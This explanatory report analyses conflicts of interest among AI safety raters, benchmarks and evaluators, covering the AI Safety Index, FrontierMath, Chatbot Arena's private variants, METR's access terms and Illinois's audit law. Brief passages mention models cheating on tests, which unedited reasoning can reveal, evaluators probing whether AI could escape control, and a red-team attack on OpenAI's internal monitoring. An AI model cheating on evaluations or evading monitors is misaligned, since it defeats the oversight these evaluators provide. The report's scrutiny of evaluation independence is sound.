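A company that does not answer the survey loses points directly, because answering it is one of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain. It can also lose points indirectly on its whistleblowing policy, which the institute scores from 0 to 10 on each of 29 items, giving a zero wherever it has no information. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, but it described one in the survey and averaged 5.6. Anthropic, which publishes its policy, averaged 5.7. The Chinese developer Z.ai answered the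 survey but skipped the whistleblowing questions and got zero.

Mistral, a French developer, did not answer and averaged 0.5. It says on its website that it has a formal whistleblowing policy and an anonymous channel for reports. The score mostly reflects that nobody outside the company could tell how well its employees are protected.

This is harsher than Leapfrog's lowest-score rule, which lost in court. But the Future of Life Institute is much more open about what it does. It prints the rule for missing information above the scores, and the scorecard has a row showing which companies answered. It also concedes that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor practice. But it leaves that caution out of the key findings, where it writes that Mistral "scored dead last on safety".

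Reviewers differed in how they treated missing evidence. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. An absence of reports is weak evidence of good conduct. The grading sheet for Google lists several disputes with employees, including a whistleblowing claim that a London tribunal later dismissed. Such lists tend to be longer for companies whose employees can sue in open court, where reporters can follow the case.

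The institute also has no way to check what companies tell it, and says it must assume official reports are truthful. A developer could therefore raise its grade by describing a policy more favourably than its own staff would. Publishing the answers partly addresses this, because an employee who knows that an answer is misleading can contradict it.

### Who answers the survey

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that companies showed little or no interest in the survey at first, but more than half now take part. "It shows that they care," he said. The share that answered fell, however, from five of eight companies for the December 2025 edition to five of nine for July 2026.

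The five were not the same. The table compares the latest results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Developer | Answered, December 2025 | Score | Answered, July 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.67 | Yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.31 | Yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.08 | Yes | 2.01 |
| Meta | No | 1.10 | Yes | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | 1.12 | Yes | 0.88 |
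| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.98 | No | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | 1.17 | No | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | 1.02 | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not rated | – | No | 0.33 |

Cumming (2025) wrote in the press release for the December edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, that five companies had taken part "for the first time". This seems to mean that five had never answered the survey in the same edition, because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had answered before. Anthropic and Google DeepMind were probably the newcomers, since the institute praised both for completing the survey.

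In both editions, every company that answered the survey scored higher than every company that did not. The smallest gap was 0.02 in December, between Z.ai and Meta, and 0.01 in July, between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The institute might be rewarding cooperation, or companies with good practices might be more willing to describe them, as the argument about silence in hospital ratings implies. A third possibility is that large American developers have more staff to fill in surveys and also publish more.

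Meta and xAI offer a better test of whether answering the survey affects a company's rank, because each changed whether it responded. In a December list of ways for companies to improve their scores "with relatively modest effort", the Future of Life Institute advised Meta to complete the survey. Meta did so and rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh.

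The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave xAI a D for governance and a C for information sharing. By July, both had fallen one full grade, to an F and a D. The survey should matter most in these two domains, but not answering it may not explain xAI's drop. DeepSeek, which answered neither survey, also lost one full grade in each, and Z.ai, which answered both, lost nearly as much. The panel seems to have become stricter with the weaker companies in general, so xAI might have fallen just as far if it had answered.

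Meta's rise is harder to explain away, because it gained in both domains while the other low-scoring companies lost ground. But Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework and improved on risk assessment. With one company moving in each direction, nobody can separate the survey's effect from that of the other changes.

Scores for companies that disclose little also seem to vary a lot between editions. DeepSeek scored 0.37 in the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), 1.02 five months later, and 0.47 in the latest edition. Its practices probably didn't change as much as its scores. Reviewers with little evidence have to rely more on their general impression of a company, and two panel members left and one joined between the last two editions.

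### Meta's grade without the survey indicator

An exact recalculation is impossible, because the reviewers chose their own weights. But suppose that each weighted the ten indicators in Information Sharing equally, and gave Meta full marks, 4.0, for answering the survey. Meta's grade in this domain was a D+, worth 1.3, so its other nine indicators averaged

(10 × 1.3 − 4.0) ÷ 9 = 1.0.

Without the survey indicator, Meta's score in the domain would fall by 0.3. The domain is one of six, so Meta's overall score would fall by 0.05, from 1.32 to 1.27. The institute appears to round scores down to the next letter grade, and a D+ starts at 1.3, so Meta would drop from a D+ to a D but stay in fourth place.

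The same calculation would put Z.ai below Alibaba Cloud, and the companies that answered would no longer all rank above those that didn't. It would change little for the other companies. On these assumptions, this indicator could raise or lower a developer's overall score by at most about 0.07 points.

The information a company gives in its answers can matter more. Alibaba Cloud scored 0.5 out of 10 for its whistleblowing policy, for which the only evidence was a public code of ethics. If Google DeepMind had said nothing about its own policy and received the same score, its governance score would have fallen by about 0.5 and its overall score from 2.01 to about 1.92, lowering its grade from C to C−. This calculation assumes that the four governance indicators count equally and that 10 points are worth an A.

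This calculation shows how much a developer can gain by answering, and why a rater that wants answers doesn't need to secretly alter grades to get them. It is not evidence that the institute is too lenient with Google DeepMind, because a company that explains how it protects whistleblowers has given reviewers a reason to think better of it.

### Grading companies on the rater's own campaigns

The institute has a conflict of interest that hospital raters mostly lack, because it campaigns on the subject it grades. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In October 2025 it organised another, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

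Endorsing the second letter is one of the ten indicators in Information Sharing. Z.ai's chief executive is the only leader of a graded company who has signed, though four OpenAI employees have too. The Future of Life Institute argues that an endorsement matters because it publicly commits a company to restraint. That is a fair reason to care about endorsements, but signing is a poor measure of how openly a company shares information, because a developer could publish everything it knows about its models and still think a ban is a mistake.

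The indicator could have lowered OpenAI's grade from C+ to C. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators equally and gave OpenAI nothing for four employees' signatures, removing this indicator would raise its domain score by 0.3 and its overall score from 2.28 to 2.33, enough for a C+. OpenAI had a C+ in December, and that grade still appears in one place in the report's text, although the scorecard shows a C.

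Another indicator in the same domain tracks companies' positions on AI laws, such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The institute openly supports such laws. When the December edition came out, Tegmark complained to reporters that American AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants" and lobby against binding safety standards, The American Bazaar reported. A company that opposes a safety law may well be less safe, but it may also think the law is badly written, and an organisation that wants such laws passed is not well placed to judge which is the case.

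The advocacy also gives the institute a reason to prefer low grades for all developers, whereas a badge seller has a reason to prefer high ones. If developers earned "A"s for regulating themselves, there would be less need for governments to do it, and the institute concludes in its report that AI safety "can no longer rest on self-governance". The survey limits this incentive, because developers that expect an F whatever they say will stop answering.

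Axios noted that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. In response to such criticism, the institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and told them to grade against absolute standards, which it publishes with the evidence. It also admits that reviewers' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments".

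The institute publishes the grading sheets, so anyone who doubts the grades could give the same sheets to seven equally qualified people who worry less about extinction and compare the results. The second panel would probably give higher grades, especially in the Existential Safety domain, where no company got more than a D+. It might well rank the companies in much the same order, because shared pessimism lowers every company's grades and does little to favour one developer over another. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the grades themselves, at least where the gaps between companies are large.

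Mistral objected to its place in the ranking, telling Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because the businesses that use them can add whatever safety controls they need. This is a reasonable complaint about indicators such as whether a developer stops customers from removing its safeguards. It does not explain why Mistral has published no safety framework, which it could do with open models too.

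### Donors and graders

Some of the institute's backers have had money in the companies it grades. Jaan Tallinn, one of its founders, led a large investment in Anthropic in 2021. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, long before he founded xAI. Anthropic now ranks first, which could suggest favouritism towards Tallinn, but xAI's F is evidence against favouritism towards Musk. A simpler explanation for Anthropic's lead is that it was the only company that published both its models' system prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot follows, and a detailed account of how its models should behave.

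The institute's largest known gift, worth several hundred million dollars, came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, who helped create the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Few raters have depended so much on one payer, but a donor who has already handed over the money has less influence over a rater than a customer who decides each year whether to renew. The gift also means the institute doesn't need money from developers. A donor's views can still matter, because people give to organisations they agree with, and an organisation that changed its position on AI might struggle to find new donors.

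The reviewers have affiliations too. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation and co-sponsored SB 53, and the grading sheets record which companies supported that law. She may not have graded that domain, since not every reviewer graded every one, and a campaigner can grade fairly. Robert Trager of Oxford University regularly advises "government and industry leaders", according to his biography in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), but that description may or may not include AI developers.

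The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. This protects reviewers from pressure by companies they might want to work with later, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether any reviewer was unusually kind or harsh to one company. Releasing the individual grades without names would let outsiders do part of that check. If all seven reviewers graded a domain, one reviewer could lower a company's score in that domain by 0.14 by giving the company a full grade less. With fewer reviewers, each would have more influence.

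### Common Sense Media's partnership with OpenAI

In January 2024 Common Sense Media announced a partnership with OpenAI to produce guidelines and educational materials on AI for parents, teachers and teenagers, and to help select family-friendly versions of ChatGPT for OpenAI's online store. Two years later, the two organisations agreed to back a joint California ballot measure on children's use of chatbots, after proposing rival ones.

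Common Sense Media says that neither a product's creators nor its own funders and partners influence its ratings. In November 2025 it published an assessment that found ChatGPT, made by its partner OpenAI, unsafe for teenagers seeking help with their mental health, along with the leading chatbots from Google, Meta and Anthropic. This suggests that its ratings are not meant only to please OpenAI.

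But criticising four competitors together does a partner little harm, since it gives parents no reason to switch from one to another. A better test would resemble the studies of how ESG ratings changed after Moody's and S&P bought the raters. Researchers could check whether ratings of OpenAI's products improved after January 2024 relative to its competitors' products, and whether testers with no tie to OpenAI found the same improvement. Common Sense Media began rating AI products only in 2023, so there are few ratings from before the partnership to compare.

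The joint ballot measure is a further problem because a nonprofit that needs a company's support for a law has a reason to avoid embarrassing that company, even if it receives no money from it. Common Sense Media's campaign made it an ally of one developer, so it could grade that developer too generously. Campaigning can also bias grades the other way, since the Future of Life Institute opposes many developers in its campaigns and could grade them too harshly.

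### What a badge would be worth

Most developers would gain nothing by advertising their grades in the AI Safety Index. The best overall grade in July 2026 was a C+. Of the 54 grades the panel gave across the six domains, only two were a B or better, and both went to Anthropic. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also warns its readers, many of whom buy technology for businesses, that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs.

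A high rank would be easier to sell than a high grade. Anthropic could advertise that it came first overall, and OpenAI that it led in risk assessment, without mentioning that the grade behind each claim was only a C+. Healthgrades similarly names the top 5 percent of hospitals, a label that doesn't show how good those hospitals are. But Anthropic led the other five domains in the institute's report, so a first-place badge would have only two possible buyers.

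The developers buying badges could afford to pay a great deal. If large companies or governments began to require a good safety grade from their suppliers, a badge might be worth millions of dollars to a developer, far more than to a hospital. But the rater would have to lower its standards or invent more categories to sell badges to more than two developers.

A rater that sold badges would also depend heavily on each customer. If all nine developers bought badges at the same price, each would supply 11 percent of the badge income. If the rater had no other income, every developer's share would exceed the SEC's 10 percent limit for credit rating agencies.

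## Benchmarks and evaluators that take money or access from AI developers

AI developers pay for some of the tests that compare their models, and they decide who may examine a model before its release. A benchmark is a set of tasks given to many AI models to compare their scores. An evaluator studies one model or company more closely and reports what the model can do and what could go wrong. A benchmark's maker or an evaluator that refuses a developer's money may still depend on the developer's cooperation.

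### OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath

The research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, with money from OpenAI. OpenAI then announced a record score on it for its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement. Taking the money was not improper, because hard problems are expensive to write and Epoch had approached several possible funders.

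According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the results, which protects it from the most obvious pressure. However, it cannot show the problems or answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. OpenAI could therefore study most of the test in advance, unlike its competitors.

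The public learned this in stages. Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing OpenAI's involvement without OpenAI's permission. Epoch asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but got it only in time for the o3 announcement that December. It then named OpenAI as its partner, but did not say who owned the problems or who could see the answers until after complaints in January 2025. The contract had never stopped Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, so Epoch was responsible for not telling them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch conceded that "we should have pushed harder" for openness from the start, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

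Besiroglu also offered two reassurances in Epoch's reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch would be able to check the company's results with a holdout set that OpenAI had not seen. But the holdout set did not exist yet, as another forum user, bruce, pointed out in *bruce's Shortform*. Epoch later described it as 50 problems that it was still finalising. OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions, so the set would not be entirely unseen.

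A holdout set works by comparison. If a model does much better on the 250 problems whose answers OpenAI has than on the 50 whose answers it lacks, the model may have learned the answers. But 50 problems make a blunt instrument. Suppose a model can really solve a quarter of the problems in each set. Chance alone will produce a gap between its two scores with a standard deviation of

√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 50 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 250) ≈ 0.067,

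or 6.7 percentage points. The gap has to reach about 13 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The holdout could expose a model that had memorised a large share of the answers, but it would probably miss an advantage of five points. It also can't rule out that a company hired mathematicians to solve the 50 questions.

None of this shows that o3's score was too high. OpenAI could have kept its promise and still benefited, for instance by using the problems to check which version of a model did best, or by announcing results on a test it knew would suit its model. The promise was also verbal, which made it harder to enforce than a written one would have been.

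Epoch promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they start work, and to publish both. It kept OpenAI as a customer, and OpenAI had meanwhile commissioned a further set of harder problems. Unlike the Future of Life Institute, Epoch takes no position on AI policy and does no lobbying, according to Epoch AI's *Support Us*.

### Private tries on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which the company LMArena runs, asks its visitors to judge the models. A visitor types a question, sees two anonymous answers, and votes for the better one. By September 2025 it had collected more than 3.5 million votes on over 400 models, as Contrary Research reported. LMArena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. On Arena's scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

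1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)),

where *A* and *B* are their scores. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) showed that some developers could enter several private versions of a model under false names, see their scores, and release only the version they preferred. It identified 27 private versions from Meta shortly before the release of its Llama 4 models. That count excluded Arena's separate leaderboards for vision and code, so the number could be higher. The version of the paper presented at the NeurIPS conference concluded that only a handful of developers benefited, and that they could withdraw scores they disliked.

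Some of the researchers had a stake in the findings. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, they began looking into this after submitting their own model, Aya Expanse, and noticing that Arena seemed to show it to voters less often than it showed commercial models. Cohere developed Aya Expanse and competes with the companies the paper criticises. It had entered no private versions before the investigation and entered four during it. The researchers' interest is a reason to check the findings, and outsiders can check much of what they found.

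LMArena does not deny the private testing. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it argued that any developer may enter as many public and private versions as it likes, as long as LMArena has the capacity, and that large developers enter more because they build more. A rule that applies to everyone can still favour developers with the resources to use it, since a small developer that has built one model cannot enter 27 versions of it.

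Publishing the best of several tries resembles ratings shopping. The scores come from one rater instead of several agencies, but the highest still tends to be too high, even if every judgement behind it is honest. The two sides disagree about the size of this bias, which depends on how much random error each score contains.

If a developer enters 20 identical copies of a model, the highest of their scores will on average exceed the true one by about 1.87 standard deviations of that error. The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* produced a gain of about 100 points from 20 versions, which takes a standard deviation of about 54. LMArena's own example suggests a much smaller figure. The same model, entered twice, scored 1069 and 1054, with margins of error of 27 points and about 20. If those are the usual 95 percent margins, the standard deviation is about 12, and the best of 20 copies would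 gain

1.87 × 12 ≈ 22 points.

A model with a 22-point lead wins about 53 percent of contests. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal of the simulation, found an even smaller effect, with negligible differences among as many as 50 identical entries. It argues that the simulated gain came entirely from the variance the researchers had chosen. This is plausible, because more votes reduce the error. LMArena has the stronger argument about luck alone, although 22 points can still change the rankings near the top.

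But the 27 models a developer enters are different versions, not copies of one model. One may write longer or friendlier answers, for example, and the developer learns which versions voters like. If it then releases a version they like, most of the gain is real because voters do prefer it. LMArena defends the practice on this ground and calls it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people, The Decoder reported. This argument supports the score as a measure of what Arena's voters like, but many people read the score as a measure of a model's ability. The argument is weak for that use because a company with more tries can tune its answers more closely to the voters. Consulting clients who learn how a rating method works gain in much the same way.

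The paper also reports that LMArena had stopped showing 205 of 243 public models to voters without announcing it, while officially listing only 47 as retired. The two counts must overlap, since they add up to more than 243. A retired model collects no new votes, so the scores of newer models depend on fewer shared opponents.

In a leaderboard policy dated 8 September 2025, LMArena describes its ranking method as open and says anyone can audit the leaderboard from the data it publishes. It publishes only a fraction of the data, so outsiders can check the formula but not every vote that went into it. LMArena could easily make a more useful disclosure by printing the number of private versions beside each score, which would show readers whether the score came from a first attempt or a twenty-seventh.

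LMArena now also sells evaluations to companies, including developers on its leaderboard. Artificial Analysis, which publishes comparisons of models' intelligence, speed and price, sells subscriptions and private testing. Like QS, both can therefore earn money from the organisations they rate. A client could also learn from a private test what scores well on the public one. Anyone with a list of their customers could study them as Chirikov studied QS's.

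### METR's free access

METR, an American nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI systems could escape their developers' control, has gone further than most raters in refusing money. It is funded by donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and cannot accept gifts from people who work at the leading ones. It takes no payment for risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. It does accept free use of developers' models, which would otherwise cost it a significant amount.

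METR's rule on gifts used to be looser. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from developers' employees, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of how METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". The current rule removes that conflict. METR can well afford it, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

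Access is harder to replace than money. For its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report before publication. Legal review can protect trade secrets, but it is less clear why communications staff should have to approve an independent assessment of their company.

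The same condition applied to a narrower job when METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether criminals could retrain its freely downloadable model, gpt-oss-120b, for dangerous purposes. METR made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI had set the guidelines for which recommendations were in scope.

METR discloses these terms at the top of its reports, which few hospital raters would do. After the GPT-5 evaluation, METR employee Lucas Sato also listed what the review had removed: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He wrote that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public report not meant as formal oversight. Readers have to take his word for the first claim. A bigger worry is that evaluators who need a developer's approval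 may leave material out of the draft because they expect an objection, and a list of redactions would not include those omissions.

There is good evidence that METR is willing to criticise a company that gives it access. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI systems doing AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and objected to Anthropic's reliance on a small staff survey. Anthropic did not end the relationship. METR lists an independent assessment in October of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and in November it reviewed the corresponding part of the company's next risk report. OpenAI likewise let a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spend three weeks attacking its internal monitoring system, and they published an account of the new weaknesses they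 had found.

These cases show that criticism is possible, but they come from companies that chose to give METR access. A developer that can't tolerate criticism would refuse access at the start, so there would be no record of a dispute.

### What an evaluator loses if access ends

METR labels each of its assessments "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Of the 22 assessments on its list up to September 2026, 19 were partnerships. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese developers that let anyone download their models.

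If a developer stopped cooperating, METR could still pay to use its models and test them after release. But it would lose access that no amount of donations could replace. It could no longer warn anyone before a model's release, read the model's unedited reasoning, which can reveal whether it is cheating on a test, or see the safeguards and monitoring inside the company.

At least 11 of METR's 22 published assessments covered OpenAI's models, including two that also covered Anthropic's. METR gets no income from OpenAI, but it relied on OpenAI's cooperation for these assessments. Rules on auditors' independence would not allow an auditor to get half its income from one client.

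In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal and argued that outside evaluators need formal arrangements and commitments on access. An evaluator whose future access is guaranteed has less reason to soften its reports.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), launched in January 2026 by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, similarly argues that credible audits require deep and secure access to information that companies do not publish. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by AVERI and Google DeepMind in which Google could not see the evaluator's test questions. This would have solved the main problem with FrontierMath, since a developer can't prepare for questions it never sees, but the evaluator still needs the developer to agree to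 the test.

### Eight payers or two thousand

A rater that charged AI developers would have very few customers. If eight developers paid equal fees, each would supply 12.5 percent of the rater's income. Leapfrog would have about 2,000 customers if two-thirds of the hospitals it grades bought something, and if they all paid the same, each would supply 0.05 percent.

Financial auditing has formal rules for this problem. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) accepts that companies pay their own auditors, but its *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021) states that the practice threatens auditors' independence. If one client of public importance, such as a listed company, supplies more than 15 percent of a firm's fees for two years running, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review its work before it signs the audit opinion. After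 five such years, the firm must give up the client unless a regulator agrees that keeping it would serve the public. For other clients, the threshold is 30 percent over five years, and the remedy is an outside review.

| Number of equal payers | Share of income from each | Above the SEC's 10 percent limit for credit agencies? | Above IESBA's 15 percent limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | Yes | Yes |
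| 6 | 16.7% | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 12.5% | Yes | No |
| 11 | 9.1% | No | No |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | No | No |

A rater with eight equal payers would therefore satisfy the accountants' rule but break the credit agencies' rule. Payments are seldom equal, and if one developer paid three times as much as each of the other seven, it would supply 30 percent of the rater's income.

An AI rater could reduce these shares by selling to other customers, such as insurers or companies that buy AI systems. IESBA also recommends that a firm find more clients to reduce its dependence on a large one. But each share measures only the revenue that one payer could threaten to withdraw. If a new and stricter test displeased all eight developers, they could all leave without coordinating, and low concentration would not protect the rater.

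### Who chooses and pays the auditor in Illinois

So far, developers have mostly given evaluators access voluntarily. On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the first US state law that will require AI developers to hire independent auditors (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). AVERI had endorsed the bill.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers that train very large models and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028 each must retain an outside auditor every year. The main terms on independence are short:

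- Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results.
- The auditor must receive all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes.
- The auditor's report must describe any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it.

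The ban on payment for results matches IESBA's rule against contingent fees and also prevents anything like badge licensing. But each developer will still choose and pay its own auditor, as Gujarat's polluting plants did, so a developer that dislikes this year's report can hire a different auditor next year.

The audit section also does not limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one developer, or expressly forbid the auditor to sell that developer advice. It does require audits to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, which a court or regulator might interpret to include rules like IESBA's. They might also decide that a large consulting contract is a financial interest. Until these questions are resolved, developers and auditors will have to interpret the section themselves.

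Choosing an auditor will be difficult because there are so few developers to audit. If eight developers divided their work equally among four specialised auditors, each auditor would get half its audit income from each of two clients. A global accounting firm would not depend on an AI developer in this way, because it would have thousands of other clients, but it might also want to sell the developer tax advice or consulting. A nonprofit funded by donors could avoid both problems. Under the Act, a developer "may" pay its auditor but does not have to, so an organisation with METR's policy on payment could apparently do the work.

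The Act gives developers less control over publication than OpenAI has had over METR's reports. A developer must publish a summary and a copy of the auditor's report within 30 days. It can remove passages only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law, and it generally has to describe what kind of material it removed and why. However, the developer makes the redactions, and the state's attorney general seems entitled to only a redacted copy on request.

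The audit is also limited to whether the developer complied with the Act's requirements, which include publishing a safety framework and following it. Developers write their own frameworks, so an auditor could correctly pass a company that had promised very little, without measuring how safe its models are.

Developers made looser commitments in September 2026. Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, OpenAI pledged to match it, and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes external auditors. These promises could go further than the Illinois law, because someone working inside a company for months may notice what an annual audit misses. But a company can withdraw a voluntary promise when a report would hurt it most. An embedded evaluator's independence will depend on who pays the salary, who can end the posting, and whether the evaluator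 may publish without the company's approval.

### Which lessons from other ratings carry over

The argument that badge sellers gain from naming more winners applies poorly to AI evaluators, which have few developers to sell to. An evaluator can still add leaderboards. Arena's separate rankings for vision and code give developers more chances to come first, much as Healthgrades' many specialties do for those it rates.

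Credit ratings of mortgage securities are a closer parallel, because a few AI developers could take their business away from a paid tester, just as a few banks could from a rating agency. The lesson of S&P's 1974 switch to charging issuers applies less readily, because S&P had many separate issuers as customers.

Reputation works only when errors come to light. For a test of ability they often do so quickly. If a benchmark rates a model highly for programming and the model writes bad programs, thousands of programmers will know within days. A wrong verdict on safety can go unnoticed for years, because even a badly protected model may never cause a disaster. Take the earlier example of a credit agency whose analysis was right 80 percent of the time and which stood to lose $10 million. If the chance of a revealing accident is 1 percent instead of 25, the expected cost of inflating a rating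 falls from $2 million to

0.8 × 0.01 × $10 million = $80,000.

Continued access to a leading developer's unreleased models could easily be worth more than that to an evaluator. The calculation leaves out evaluators' consciences and donors who would object to a lenient report long before any accident. It still suggests that safety evaluators should rely less on their reputations than raters whose mistakes are easy to see.

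Illinois could make some errors more visible. Developers will have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one has occurred, so officials could compare each company's incidents with what its auditor wrote. The public mostly could not make this comparison, because the Act exempts the incident reports from the state's freedom of information law, and because the state's annual summaries, which begin by January 2029, will include only anonymised totals.

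The ESG studies are more useful here for their method than for their results. Researchers could apply the method to hundreds of AI models, but so few companies make those models that one unusual developer could skew the findings. Even Chirikov's small study had 28 universities. With only eight or nine developers, it may never be possible to determine statistically whether money or access has biased a rating, so the terms of each contract matter more than they would in a larger industry.

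AI evaluators can depend on developers for access in almost the same way that Leapfrog depends on hospitals for answers, because neither kind of dependence requires a payment. The evaluators may have an even stronger incentive to be lenient. Leapfrog could lose one hospital and still grade nearly 3,000, whereas METR would lose half its subject matter if it lost access to OpenAI's models.
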